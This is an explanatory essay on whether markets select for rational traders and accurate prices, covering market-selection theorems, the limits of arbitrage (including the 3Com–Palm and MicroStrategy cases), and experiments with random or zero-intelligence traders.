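Blume and Easley modeled market selection in an economy where firms grow only by reinvesting what they earn. If this economy settles down, only profit maximizers remain, as Friedman expected, but it may never settle down. As efficient firms grow, they change prices, and so change which firms are most profitable. Inefficient firms can even drive out efficient ones. An economist who assumed that all firms maximize profits would then describe the long run incorrectly.

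The economist Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, had already built models of selection among firms that follow fixed decision rules. When prices stay constant and all firms have the same technology, the firms that maximize profit reinvest it, grow fastest and take over the market. For selection to work this way, profit has to turn into growth, since an owner who spends all her profits on herself doesn't spread her methods. The firm also has to keep the rule that made it profitable, because otherwise its growth doesn't spread that rule. Nelson and Winter noticed a further difficulty, that the most profitable rule in one set of market conditions may not be the most profitable in another.

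All of this assumes that firms are too small to affect prices by themselves. A large firm can survive by damaging its rivals. In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer considers a firm that gives up some profit in a way that costs its profit-maximizing competitors even more, and so may outlast them.

### Why a profit maximizer eventually fails

Even without such rivals, maximizing profit can be a poor way to survive. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models firms with uncertain earnings that go bankrupt when they run out of capital. The paper defines profit as the expected total of a firm's payments to its investors, with later payments counting for less.

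Money kept in the firm protects it against losses, but each extra dollar is less useful than the one before. Beyond a certain reserve, investors do better to take the money out. A profit-maximizing firm therefore never holds more than a fixed reserve, and given unlimited time, a run of losses is certain to use it up.

For example, suppose a firm has a 60% chance of gaining $1 million each year and a 40% chance of losing $1 million, and that it pays out everything above a reserve of $5 million. Whenever the reserve is full, there is a 1% chance that the next five years will all bring losses and bankrupt the firm. If it survives, it will refill the reserve and face the same risk again, so sooner or later it will fail. If the firm instead started with $5 million and never paid anything out, it would have an 87% chance of surviving forever, because its reserve would usually grow too large for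 any likely run of losses to exhaust. It could also pay its investors a steady amount below its average earnings and still have some chance of surviving forever.

A firm with an unusually good project can hold money back rather than maximize profit and still attract investors, because it only has to offer them the return they could get elsewhere. If new firms with varied policies keep arriving, the cautious ones accumulate while the maximizers enter and fail. After a long time, almost none of the surviving firms are profit maximizers.

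Dutta and Radner argue that this result still holds if failing firms can raise new money, as long as raising it becomes more expensive each time. They accept that the threat of a takeover could weaken the result by stopping firms from hoarding so much. If everyone could instantly copy the best project, competition for funds would force every funded firm to maximize profit, and all would eventually fail.

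The firms that fail have not made a mistake, because their investors expected to receive more from them than from a cautious firm with the same project, and took the money out while the firms were doing well. Selection favored the firms that were best at surviving, even though investors could expect more from others.

### Two traders and a coin

Selection among traders is easier to analyze because a bet moves money directly from people who judged badly to people who judged well. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) analyze a market where traders bet repeatedly on an event with two possible outcomes, such as a coin toss. Before each toss, traders can buy tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. The market is complete because there is a ticket for every possible outcome.

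The traders have log utility, which means that the utility of a sum is its logarithm, so every doubling adds the same utility. Each trader has a discount factor, which measures patience. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 values utility in the next period at 95% of the same utility now. Because she has log utility, she saves 95% of her wealth each period and divides these savings between the two kinds of ticket in proportion to the probabilities she gives them, whatever the tickets cost.

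Suppose a trader has wealth w and discount factor β, gives heads a probability p, and can buy heads tickets at a price q. She spends βpw on them, so she gets βpw/q tickets, and this is her wealth if the coin lands heads. When we compare two equally patient traders, β and q are the same for both and cancel out. After each toss,

new wealth ratio (A to B) = old wealth ratio × (A's probability for what happened / B's probability for what happened)

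Let the coin be fair, and let A believe that the chance of heads is 0.5 while B believes it is 0.6. Heads multiplies A's wealth relative to B's by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, and tails multiplies it by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25. B gets ahead whenever the coin lands heads, but one head and one tail together leave A about 4% better off relative to him. The average change in the logarithm of the ratio is

½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204

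A therefore gains about 2% a period. A tenfold gain takes about ln 10 / 0.0204, or 113 periods. If the two start with equal wealth, B still has about a 13% chance of being richer after 113 periods.

The price of a heads ticket is the average of the traders' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. It starts at 55 cents if they are equally rich and falls to about 51 cents once A has ten times as much as B. As Blume and Easley point out, wealth moves between traders exactly as probability moves between hypotheses under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. The price therefore moves toward the coin's true probability even though neither trader changes their mind. But it can settle only at a probability that some trader believes. If the two traders had believed 0.6 and 0.7, the price would have settled at 60 cents and stayed wrong.

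A smaller error would have made B lose wealth far more slowly, because his rate of loss grows roughly with the square of his error. If he had believed 0.51, A would have needed about 11,500 periods for her tenfold gain, which is about 30 years of daily bets or 11,500 years of yearly ones.

Now suppose B is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.98 to A's 0.95. Because A saves less, each period also multiplies her relative wealth by 0.95/0.98, which lowers its logarithm by about 0.0311. This outweighs the 0.0204 she gains from being right. B's relative wealth therefore grows by about 1% a period and increases tenfold in about 216 periods. In the long run he owns nearly everything, and the market prices heads as if its chance were 60%. He would still have won if he had believed the chance was as high as about 62%.

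B wins because he spends less of his wealth, and both his saving and A's impatience are consistent with expected utility theory. Anyone who predicts that the better-informed trader will win has to assume that the traders are equally patient, or at least that the more patient ones are not too badly mistaken.

### When markets favor accurate beliefs

The result in the coin example does not depend on its use of log utility. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000, for one kind of economy with complete markets, that if some traders predict accurately, only accurate traders survive among those who are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006) proved a more general theorem in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. If markets are complete and the total amount of goods neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards zero, discount factors and beliefs determine who survives, and attitudes to risk make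 no difference.

For repeated events like the coin tosses, each trader has a survival index:

survival index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy

Relative entropy measures how far a trader's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero for A and 0.0204 for B. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that her consumption falls towards zero. In the example where B is more patient, A's index is about −0.051 and B's is −0.041, so A vanishes.

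Complete markets matter because they let people ruin themselves through trades they are happy to make. Someone who is sure that a coin will land heads 60% of the time in the long run thinks a future with half heads is practically impossible, so he gladly sells whatever he would have had in that future to buy more in the futures he expects. If the coin turns out to be fair, he is left with nothing.

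If some of these trades are unavailable, the theorem can fail. Blume and Easley give an example with one asset and two buyers. One buyer knows that the asset will double her money, while the other, an optimist, thinks it will triple his. Their utility functions make them save more when they expect a higher return, so the optimist saves more in every period. The well-informed buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from a half to under 2% in ten periods. She knows he is wrong, but no available trade lets her profit from his mistake. If traders could buy a ticket that paid out only when the asset doubled their money, she could bet against him. In a more complicated version of the example that allows such bets, she survives and the optimist vanishes.

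Blume and Easley admit that their example is contrived, and it doesn't show how often real markets fail in this way. But real markets are incomplete, because nobody can insure against every possible future. The theorem is therefore more useful as a guide to what could go wrong than as a description of a stock exchange.

In a 1991 paper, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann gave a different argument for the survival of bad traders. Noise traders who underestimate risk take more of it and so earn higher returns on average. The paper argues that as a group they can come to dominate the market, although any one of them will probably do badly.

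Suppose a reckless trader's wealth is equally likely to grow by 80% or to halve in each period. On average it grows by 15%, but one good period and one bad one leave him with 90% of what he had, so a typical trader slowly goes broke. With infinitely many such traders, a few would always be lucky enough to keep the group's total wealth growing, but any finite number of them would all eventually go broke. Blume and Easley show that the 1991 argument depends on taking the number of traders to infinity before taking time to infinity. They also object that prices in that argument do not respond to noise traders' actions, so nobody can profit from their mistakes.

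I think better decision makers do outlast reckless ones in the long run, but it can take a very long time. In a big market, a few members' lucky fortunes may keep the reckless group rich for many periods before it declines.

### Growth, speed and influence on prices

The condition that total wealth stays bounded also matters. In a growing economy people expect to be richer later, and those who mind uneven consumption over time least save the most. Suppose A and B are again equally patient, but B's utility is the square root of his consumption and total wealth grows by 5% each period. The growth gives B an advantage of about 0.024 a period, which is more than the 0.0204 he loses by misjudging the coin, so he eventually holds nearly all the wealth. Blume and Easley note that this has nothing to do with risk tolerance, since the same effect would appear in an economy with no uncertainty.

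Leonid Kogan and colleagues showed in 2006 that a trader with mistaken beliefs can keep influencing prices even after his share of wealth has become negligible. This can happen because prices depend partly on rare, extreme outcomes, and he may have bet heavily on those.

Worse decision makers can also outlast better ones. Massari's preliminary paper *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (2014) compares traders who learn the odds by Bayes' rule with an infinitely large crowd whose members each hold a different fixed belief. If everyone is less averse to risk than log utility implies, the learners vanish, because most people in the crowd are convinced that prices are wrong and save more to bet against them. Prices still become accurate, because the members of the crowd who get rich are those whose beliefs happened to fit the results.

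The slowness of selection is probably the most serious practical problem. In 2008, Hongjun Yan put realistic numbers into a model of this kind and found that selection could take hundreds of years to substantially reduce a mistaken investor's share of wealth. The coin example makes this plausible, since a small error costs so little per period. If an investor will retire in thirty years, selection that slow will do little to reduce his wealth or his effect on prices before then.

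The theorems also assume a standard way of adding up utility over time. Jaroslav Borovička (2020) studied traders whose attitude to risk is separate from their attitude to uneven consumption over time, as many models in finance now assume. For plausible parameter values, traders with wrong beliefs can survive alongside those with more accurate ones, and in some cases take over the economy.

### Traders who break the axioms

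Every trader in these theorems maximizes expected utility, including the ones who vanish. B is coherent, since his probabilities for heads and tails add up to 1 and he can keep betting on them after thousands of tosses without contradicting himself. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next toss from the previous ones, however foolish, fits some coherent set of beliefs about the whole sequence. B loses because his probabilities are wrong for a fair coin. His example shows that traders can lose out by being inaccurate, but not whether they lose out by being incoherent.

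An incoherent trader may even do better than B. The agent described earlier, who gives a statement and its negation a probability of 0.51 each, would give 0.51 to both heads and tails. If she divides her savings between the tickets in proportion to her beliefs, she puts half on each, as A does. If she is also as patient as A, her wealth keeps pace with A's forever, and the two of them drive B out of the market. A bookmaker could take her money by selling her both tickets at 51 cents, but in this market she pays the same prices as everyone else.

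Some economists have studied selection among rules of behavior without assuming that the rules come from preferences. Blume and Easley report that if one trader's rule makes her share of wealth grow faster than any other rule would, she ends up with all the wealth. Her share grows fastest if she saves at least as large a fraction of her wealth as anyone else and bets according to the true probabilities. Someone with log utility and correct beliefs would behave this way, but so might someone who had learned the rule from a book. A coherent trader with a different utility function may bet differently and lose to a trader whose rule fits no utility function.

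The best-studied traders who break Savage's axioms are averse to ambiguity, which means they prefer known odds to unknown ones. In a common model, such a trader considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the one that makes it look worst. If she thinks the chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, she will pay at most 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, but she will want at least 60 cents to issue one herself. At a market price of 50 cents, she neither buys nor sells.

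Scott Condie asked in 2008 whether ambiguity-averse traders survive in complete markets alongside expected-utility maximizers with correct beliefs. According to Blume and Easley, he found that their survival depends on whether the economy as a whole faces risk. If the total amount of goods is certain, an ambiguity-averse trader with a safe income can survive by refusing every bet and keeping what she has, but she has no effect on prices.

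If the total is uncertain, somebody has to bear the risk, and whoever does earns a reward. A trader who bears none of it gradually falls behind those who do. If she bears some, she acts like an expected-utility maximizer who believes the worst probabilities in her range, and she vanishes for the same reason B did when he was no more patient than A. Condie's result requires the true probability to lie strictly inside her range, so she loses even though she never ruled out the truth.

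This is evidence of selection against one way of breaking the axioms, which happens because excessive caution leads to the same bets as a false belief. It gives no general reason to expect markets to remove people with circular preferences or probabilities that don't add up. Whether they lose money depends on which trades they make and at what prices, and the trader with two beliefs of 0.51 can go on indefinitely without losing any.

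## Arbitrage: how a few well-informed traders can correct a price, and when they cannot

Market selection makes prices more accurate by moving wealth away from people who judge badly, which can take a very long time. Arbitrage can be much faster because it corrects the price directly, without waiting for those people to lose their money. If the same bond costs $99 in one city and $101 in another, a trader can keep buying it in the first and selling it in the second until her orders close the gap. The people who were overpaying then pay a fair price, even though they know no more about bonds than before.

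### What has to go right

The argument has four steps, and each depends on a condition.

1. A price is wrong compared with the price of something very similar. Without a close substitute, the trader is only making a bet. If she sells technology shares and buys oil shares, peace in the Middle East could ruin her even if she was right that technology shares were too expensive.
2. Somebody notices, and can tell a mistake from a good reason. One share may be cheaper than another because it is riskier, harder to sell or more heavily taxed.
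3. She can trade against the mistake cheaply. If the price is too low, she buys. If it is too high, she has to sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them.
4. She can wait until the price recovers. This takes money and patience, and it helps if there is a date on which the two prices have to meet.

Thomas Russell and Richard Thaler asked what mistaken traders do to prices in *The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets* (1988), which first appeared in 1985. Thaler, in *The End of Behavioral Finance*, an article from 1999, set out the main conditions under which rational traders completely undo the effect of the others. He imagined two assets, X and Y, that are worth exactly the same, although nobody can turn one into the other. The rational traders know this, but the rest think X is worth more. For the two prices to be equal:

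- The mistaken traders must not control too much of the money.
- Short selling must cost nothing.
- Only the rational traders may sell short.
- On some date, everyone must learn how X and Y really compare.
- The rational traders must be able to wait until that date.

Short selling is supposed to correct the price, but the third condition is needed because the mistaken traders could otherwise sell short too. If the prices were equal, they would sell Y short because they think X is the better asset, and the prices would not stay equal.

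Thaler calls these conditions tough to meet, but they are the conditions for a perfect correction. A market that falls a little short of them may still get prices nearly right. If short selling costs 1% instead of nothing, we might expect prices to be off by about 1%. The last condition is different, because a trader who cannot wait may not dare to correct even a large error.

### The risk that a mistake gets worse

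Waiting can be risky even when everyone knows what an asset will pay. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990) models two assets that pay the same fixed dividend forever. Anyone can exchange a unit of the first for $1 at any time, so its price never changes. The supply of the second is fixed, and its price depends on what people will pay for it.

Rational investors know that the second asset is worth $1 too. But everyone in the model buys assets when young and has to sell them when old, and the price they get depends on the mood of the next generation's noise traders. A rational investor can therefore lose money on an asset even though its dividends are certain.

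Suppose the noise traders are right on average, but each generation misjudges the asset's future price by a random amount ρ. The price today is then

price = 1 + μρ/(1 + r) − 2γμ²σ²/(r(1 + r)²)

μ is the share of investors who are noise traders, r is the dividend, σ² is the variance of the noise traders' errors, and γ measures how much investors dislike risk. The middle term is the effect of the noise traders' current mood. The last term is a permanent discount, which investors demand because that mood may change before they sell.

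For example, suppose 30% of investors are noise traders, the dividend is 5 cents, the errors have a standard deviation of 10 cents, and γ is 1. The asset sells for about 97 cents on average. It rises to nearly $1 when the noise traders are 10 cents too optimistic and falls to about 94 cents when they are 10 cents too pessimistic. The rational investors know all this but still don't bet enough to bring the price to $1, because the noise traders' unpredictability makes betting against them risky.

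Here, noise traders who are moderately too optimistic earn more on average than rational investors, as some noise traders do in the same four economists' 1991 paper on survival.

The result depends on two assumptions. First, the noise traders must make the same mistake across the whole market. Otherwise, a rational investor could spread her money over many unrelated mistakes and face little risk. Second, the rational investor must have a short horizon. As investors in the model become able to wait longer, the price approaches $1. Real investors live through many trading periods, but a fund manager whose clients review her results every few months may have to act as though her horizon were short.

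### Trading with other people's money

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines the relationship between fund managers and their clients. The few people who know enough to spot a mispricing in a specialized market trade mostly with money from banks, endowments and wealthy families. These clients can't understand the trades, so they judge a manager by her results.

Even a trade that is certain to pay off can require more money before it does. Suppose two identical contracts for German government bonds sell for 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader who buys in London and sells in Frankfurt will make 5,000 marks by the delivery date. But she has to deposit 6,500 marks with the exchanges to begin, and if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, she immediately owes another 5,000. If she cannot raise the money, she has to close the trade at a loss,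 even though it would have paid off had she held it until delivery.

Shleifer and Vishny's model shows how this affects prices. In a scaled-up version of their numerical example, an asset is worth $100 million, which everyone will learn at the last of three dates. At the first date, pessimistic noise traders spend only $70 million on it. Specialist funds know its value but have only $20 million, all of which they spend on it. The price of the whole asset is the total the two groups spend, $90 million.

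By the second date the noise traders may have realized their mistake, or they may have become gloomier and be willing to spend only $60 million. If they are gloomier, the price falls and the funds lose money. For every dollar lost, the clients withdraw another 20 cents. The price now depends on how much money the funds have left (F), and F depends on the price, so we have to solve for both together. In millions of dollars,

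price = 60 + F

F = 20 − 1.2 × 20 × (90 − price)/90

The solution is a price of $76.4 million, with $16.4 million left in the funds. Anyone who buys at that price will make 31% by the last date, compared with 11% for someone who bought at the start. Although this is when the funds have most reason to buy, they had to sell some of the asset to repay their clients, which reduced their share of it from 22.2% to 21.4%.

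How far the price falls depends on the clients:

| What clients do when the funds lose money | Price at the second date | Money left in the funds |
|---|---|---|
| Replace all the losses | $80.0 million | $20.0 million |
| Neither add nor withdraw money | $77.1 million | $17.1 million |
| Withdraw 20 cents per dollar lost | $76.4 million | $16.4 million |
| Withdraw $1 per dollar lost | $72.0 million | $12.0 million |

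With Shleifer and Vishny's figure of 20 cents, noise traders cause most of the fall, and withdrawals lower the price by less than $1 million. Clients would have to be considerably more nervous for withdrawals to lower it much.

These figures assume that the funds invest everything at the first date. With withdrawals of 20 cents, they do so only if the chance of the noise traders becoming gloomier is below 35%. If the chance is 50%, they invest only $17.4 million. The price then starts at $87.4 million instead of $90 million, so their caution makes the first price less accurate.

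The clients are acting reasonably, because they can't tell whether a manager had bad luck or bad judgment. Shleifer and Vishny accept that withdrawals may come late, that some funds restrict them, and that traders with their own money can step in. In their model, arbitrage makes money and improves prices on average, but it is weakest when prices are furthest from their true value.

Something similar happened to the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Royal Dutch and Shell were separate companies that had agreed in 1907 to merge their interests on a 60/40 basis, so their total market values should have had the same ratio. Thaler recounts that the ratio had at times differed from 60/40 by more than 35%. The fund had bought the cheaper share and sold the other short. In August 1998, when the gap was relatively large, the fund was in trouble elsewhere and had to reduce its bet.

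### 3Com and Palm

Royal Dutch and Shell had no date on which their prices had to meet. *Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) studies in detail a case from March 2000 that had such a date, almost no risk, and a pricing mistake that anyone could find by multiplication.

3Com, a profitable company that sold computer networks, owned Palm, which made handheld computers. 3Com sold 5% of Palm to the public on March 2. It announced that it would give the other 95% to its own shareholders before the end of the year, if the tax authorities approved, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Anyone who bought a 3Com share was therefore buying about 1.525 Palm shares plus a piece of 3Com's other business, which included more than $10 a share in cash and securities.

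Palm closed at $95.06 on its first day, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least 1.525 × $95.06, or about $145. It closed at $81.81, down from $104.13 the day before. These prices implied a value of −$63 a share for the rest of 3Com, or about −$22 billion in total. Newspapers reported the discrepancy the next day, but the implied value did not become positive until the 48th day of trading.

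The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but there were few Palm shares to borrow. Only 5% of Palm's shares were trading. Individuals owned many of these, and the brokers and institutions that held much of the remainder had generally agreed not to lend them right after the sale. By the first reporting date, short sellers had sold the equivalent of 19% of the tradable shares. The figure was 45% a month later and peaked at 148% in July. It could exceed 100% because a buyer of borrowed shares can lend them out again. The implied value of the rest of 3Com rose as short selling increased.

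Borrowing Palm shares cost up to 35% a year, but that fee can't fully explain why traders didn't correct the price. Between the first day and the day before 3Com handed over its Palm shares in July, 3Com fell 17% and Palm fell 61%, so the trade would have gained 44% before costs. Five months of borrowing at 35% a year would have taken only about 14 points of that gain. But many traders couldn't find shares to borrow at any price, and those who did might have had to return them at any moment or put up more money if Palm rose.

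Option prices better indicate the total cost of betting against Palm. Two weeks after the sale, traders could use options to bet against Palm until November, but only on terms equivalent to selling it at $39.12 a share when the shares traded at $55.25. At options-market prices, the rest of 3Com was worth slightly more than nothing. Lamont made some money from small price gaps that remained.

Lamont and Thaler argue that the large fees an owner could earn by lending Palm shares did not justify the price, because somebody always has to hold each share without lending it. Those people held $2.5 billion of Palm when they could have bought it more cheaply through 3Com. Some may not have known about the alternative, and others may have hoped to sell within days to someone even more optimistic.

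Palm was an extreme case but not the only one. Lamont and Thaler looked at 18 similar sales between 1996 and 2000 and found six in which share prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company. Companies sometimes make short selling harder on purpose. In a 2005 research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Lamont describes 266 firms that threatened, accused or took action against short sellers. Over the following year, their shares returned about 2% a month less than expected, which suggests that they had been overpriced and that the prices were slow to correct.

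Most large companies' shares are cheap to borrow, so errors as blatant as Palm's are probably rare. But Lamont and Thaler argue that Palm should have been easy for the market to price correctly, and that arbitrage's failure there makes it hard to trust arbitrage to correct errors that are riskier to bet against, such as the high prices of internet companies in general at that time.

### A company worth three times its bitcoin

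In November 2024 the software company MicroStrategy, now called Strategy, reported that it owned 331,200 bitcoin. At about $94,000 each, they were worth roughly $31 billion, while the stock market valued the whole company at around $100 billion. Its software business was far too small to explain the difference, and investors could easily have bought bitcoin without paying three times the price.

The main obstacle here was that a trader could not know how long she would have to wait, because the company had not promised to hand over its bitcoin on any date. Suppose she had sold $100 of the shares short when the company was worth twice its bitcoin, and bought $100 of bitcoin to protect herself against a rise in its price. If the ratio then rose to three while bitcoin stayed at the same price, she would have lost $50. By late 2025 the premium had almost disappeared, so she would have made money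 if she had enough to keep the trade open until then.

MicroStrategy's price was less clearly a mistake than Palm's. The company was selling billions of dollars of new shares at the high price and buying more bitcoin with the money, which increased the amount of bitcoin behind each existing share. That could justify some premium, but only as long as other people kept paying it.

### Prices that are wrong but safe from traders

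People who say that a market is rational may mean that its prices are right or only that nobody can profit from the errors. The finance professor Mark Rubinstein, who debated Thaler on the subject in 1999, separated the two claims. Rubinstein (2001), in *Rational Markets*, gave markets three grades:

- A market is maximally rational if every investor in it is rational.
- It is rational if prices are what they would be if every investor were rational.
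- It is minimally rational if prices are not at that level but rational investors still have no way to make abnormal profits.

Rubinstein thought no financial economist seriously believed that markets deserve the first grade. He argued that developed markets clearly deserve at least the third and, with some qualifications, the second.

His best evidence is the record of professional investors. He compared an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index, with 78 similar funds over the 15 years to July 1999. The index fund came sixth and earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than the median fund. About a third of the original funds had probably closed by 1999, presumably because they did badly, so the index fund probably ranked sixth out of about 120. If thousands of well-paid, full-time investors can't beat the index, there can't be many easy profits in the market.

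Rubinstein explained this partly by overconfidence. He compared the market to a nearly exhausted gold mine where an occasional nugget keeps too many miners digging. In his view, investors who overrate their skill spend more on research than they earn from it, and the extra research makes prices more accurate by adding information that wasn't profitable to collect.

The fund records are good evidence that profits are hard to find but much weaker evidence that prices are right. Fund managers would do just as badly if prices were often wrong in ways they could not predict or trade against. Thaler accepted the evidence about fund managers and still thought many prices were irrational. He pointed out that a drunk's path across a field is also unpredictable, but that doesn't make it rational.

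Rubinstein had more direct arguments for the second grade. Closed-end funds, which own a fixed pool of investments, often trade for less than those investments are worth. He argued that investors might reasonably pay less because of the funds' fees, hidden tax bills and poor management. He also cited a study of 94 funds, in which those with larger discounts went on to perform worse. This may well explain many of the discounts, but bad management can't explain share prices that imply the rest of a company is worth −$22 billion, because shareholders can't lose more than they paid.

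Palm's price fits the third grade, minimal rationality. Lamont and Thaler point out that the price was wrong even though it offered traders no easy profit. Minimal rationality is enough for a saver who only wants to know whether to pay someone to pick shares. But a company deciding whether to build more handheld computers needs prices that are right, and Palm's would have misled it badly. Palm's price would also have misled anyone who took it as a prediction of what ideal traders would have thought.

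### Decisions that nobody can trade against

Arbitrageurs also need something to trade. Rubinstein accepted that a company sometimes pays too much when it takes over another, and that the rest of the market can do nothing about it. Outsiders can profit from the mistake only if they know in advance which company will overpay, and even then their trades may not prevent it. Traders can't correct most other decisions either. When a manager hires the wrong person or a patient refuses a useful treatment, there is no asset that a better-informed outsider could sell short.

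Outsiders who can profit from a mistake often do so by encouraging it. Econlib (2016) relays Thaler's example of extended warranties on consumer goods, which bring in $27 billion a year although economists and *Consumer Reports* agree that nobody should buy them. A rival who knows this cannot bet against the warranties. He would earn nothing by persuading customers not to buy them, but he could earn a good deal by selling them himself.

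Russell and Thaler's *The Relevance of Quasi Rationality in Competitive Markets* opens with a Shel Silverstein poem about a boy who thinks that more coins are always better. He swaps a dollar bill for two quarters, the quarters for three dimes, the dimes for four nickels and the nickels for five pennies. He has lost 95 cents and is delighted. His trades don't change the value of a quarter, because everyone else knows what one is worth. An economist who assumed that people value coins correctly would therefore get the price right but be wrong about every trade the boy made. The people who traded with him gained from his mistake, so they had no reason to correct him.

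## Orderly markets made of irrational traders

Some predictions of rational-choice theory hold even in markets where nobody chooses sensibly. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker showed that shoppers who choose at random still buy less, on average, of whatever becomes more expensive.

### Shoppers who choose at random

Suppose a shopper has $60 a month for tea and coffee and spends a random share of it on tea, with every share equally likely. On average she spends $30 on tea, which buys 15 packets at $2 each. If the price rises to $3, the same $30 buys only 10. Even if she gets an extra $15 a month, enough to afford her old average purchases at the new price, she spends an average of $37.50 on tea and gets 12.5 packets. She buys less tea on average because each dollar buys less of it, whether or not she has noticed the price.

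Becker assumed that every combination on the budget line was equally likely. *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (Peck, 2006) shows that the result holds for any probabilities, because only the average share of money spent on tea matters. Under Becker's assumption, the shopper's average purchases are exactly those of a rational person who always spends half her money on tea. But the probabilities must stay the same when the price changes. If shoppers took the higher price as a sign of quality and spent more than three quarters of their money on tea, they would buy more of it than before.

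The theory does much worse at predicting a single shopper. After the price rise, she has a one in three chance of buying more tea than the month before. But total sales to 10,000 shoppers like her fall from about 150,000 packets to about 100,000, and chance will rarely move either figure by much more than 1%.

Becker offered this as a defense of the usual theory. Economists can be right about markets even if they are wrong about how people decide, he argued, so they may as well keep assuming rationality. The statistician Cosma Shalizi drew the opposite conclusion in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018). If budgets alone explain why sales fall, the assumption of rationality is unnecessary, and economists should not rely on it for anything else without separate evidence. For example, they often use it to infer from purchases how much people would gain or lose from a policy.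 The random shoppers have no preferences, but an economist who assumed they were rational would infer from their total purchases that they like tea and coffee equally.

Shalizi's objection seems right and is close to Simon's reply to Friedman. After examining six experiments that compared real people with Becker's random shoppers, Moscati and Tubaro also judged the as-if defense "weak" in *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (2011).

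The economist Israel Kirzner replied that Becker had not eliminated rationality. As Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Kirzner pointed out that Becker's shoppers take market prices as given. Somebody has to set those prices and change them when tea runs short.

### Traders who bid at random

Random traders can also set prices, within limits. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the people in a market experiment with programs that named prices at random. Ladley (2012) describes the design in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*. Each of the 12 traders was either a buyer, given a value for a unit of some good, or a seller, given a cost for it. Any trader could name a price at any time, and a trade took place whenever a buyer's bid met a seller's offer. Some programs chose any whole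 number from 1 to 200, while others chose at random only from prices at which they would not make a loss.

Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the traders' total gains divided by the largest gains possible. Business students and the random programs that avoided losses both achieved nearly 99%. The completely random programs achieved at most about 90%.

A small example shows why avoiding losses helps so much. A buyer values a good at $150. One seller can supply it for $50 and another for $130, so a trade with the cheaper seller creates a gain of $100 and a trade with the other only $20. All three keep naming random prices until the buyer's bid is at least as high as the lower offer. If they can name any price from $0 to $200, the sellers are equally likely to get the sale, and the average gain is $60.

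If nobody accepts a loss, the expensive seller must ask at least $130 and the buyer never bids above $150, so they rarely agree. The cheaper seller gets the sale about 96% of the time, and the average gain rises to about $97. Nobody is trying to find the best trade, but the rule against losses makes it by far the most likely.

Gode and Sunder concluded that the high efficiency came mostly from the structure of the auction, not from the traders' intelligence or desire for profit. They considered the rule against losses a budget constraint that the market imposes. Gjerstad and Shachat object in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that no market could impose such a rule. An auctioneer can stop a buyer from bidding money she doesn't have, but not from bidding more than the good is worth to her, because he doesn't know how much that is. In their view, the programs that avoid losses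 already have a basic form of rationality, and the completely random programs do worse because they lack it.

The result also depends on letting random traders keep replacing their bids. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that when they can't, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient. According to Ladley, efficiency also drops when they trade in several linked markets.

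Programs that trade at random are much worse than people at finding the right price. Gjerstad and Shachat measured how much prices varied within a trading period and found a median standard deviation of 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for people. A simple program that learned from past bids which offers would succeed did about as well as people, at 1.74.

Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price can differ significantly from the theoretical price when supply and demand are not symmetrical. For instance, if every seller has a cost of $50 and there are more sellers than buyers, competition should push the price down to about $50. But random sellers who avoid losses ask for $50 or more, usually a lot more, and never learn to undercut one another, so the average price stays above that level. When Cliff and Bruten gave the programs a simple form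 of learning, the programs' results came significantly closer to those of people.

How intelligent traders need to be depends on what one wants to predict, as Sunder (2022) also argues in *Importance of Being Intelligent*. In a simple auction, traders need very little intelligence to realize most of the possible gains from trade, but they need to learn something for prices to settle.

### When mistakes cancel and when they spread

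Averaging people's estimates cancels only the errors they don't share. Suppose 10,000 people estimate the value of a share, and their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of $20. Their average estimate will typically be within about 20 cents of the truth. If they also all tend to overestimate by $5, the average will be about $5 too high, and adding more people won't fix it. Fehr and Tyran (2005), in *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes*, point out that most of the mistakes psychologists have documented are shared in this way.

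The effect of a shared mistake depends on how everyone else reacts to it. Two people's actions are strategic substitutes if one person doing more gives the other a reason to do less, and strategic complements if it gives the other a reason to do more. In models from the 1980s, the economists John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman showed that rational people offset others' mistakes when actions are substitutes and partly imitate those mistakes when actions are complements.

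Suppose the correct price for a product has just fallen from $18 to $6, but a quarter of firms are still charging $18. The other firms are rational and know this. Let m be the share of mistaken firms, e their error, and b the amount by which a rational firm changes its price when the average price rises by $1. The average price is then wrong by

error in the average = me / (1 − (1 − m)b)

Here m is 0.25 and e is $12.

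| How rational firms react | b | What they charge | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| They offset the mistake (substitutes) | −0.9 | $4.39 | $7.79 |
| They ignore it | 0 | $6.00 | $9.00 |
| They imitate it (complements) | 0.9 | $14.31 | $15.23 |

The same number of firms make the same mistake in every row, but the average price is about five times as far from $6 when prices are complements as when they are substitutes. The rational firms in the bottom row set the prices that are best for them, which an observer might easily mistake for irrational ones.

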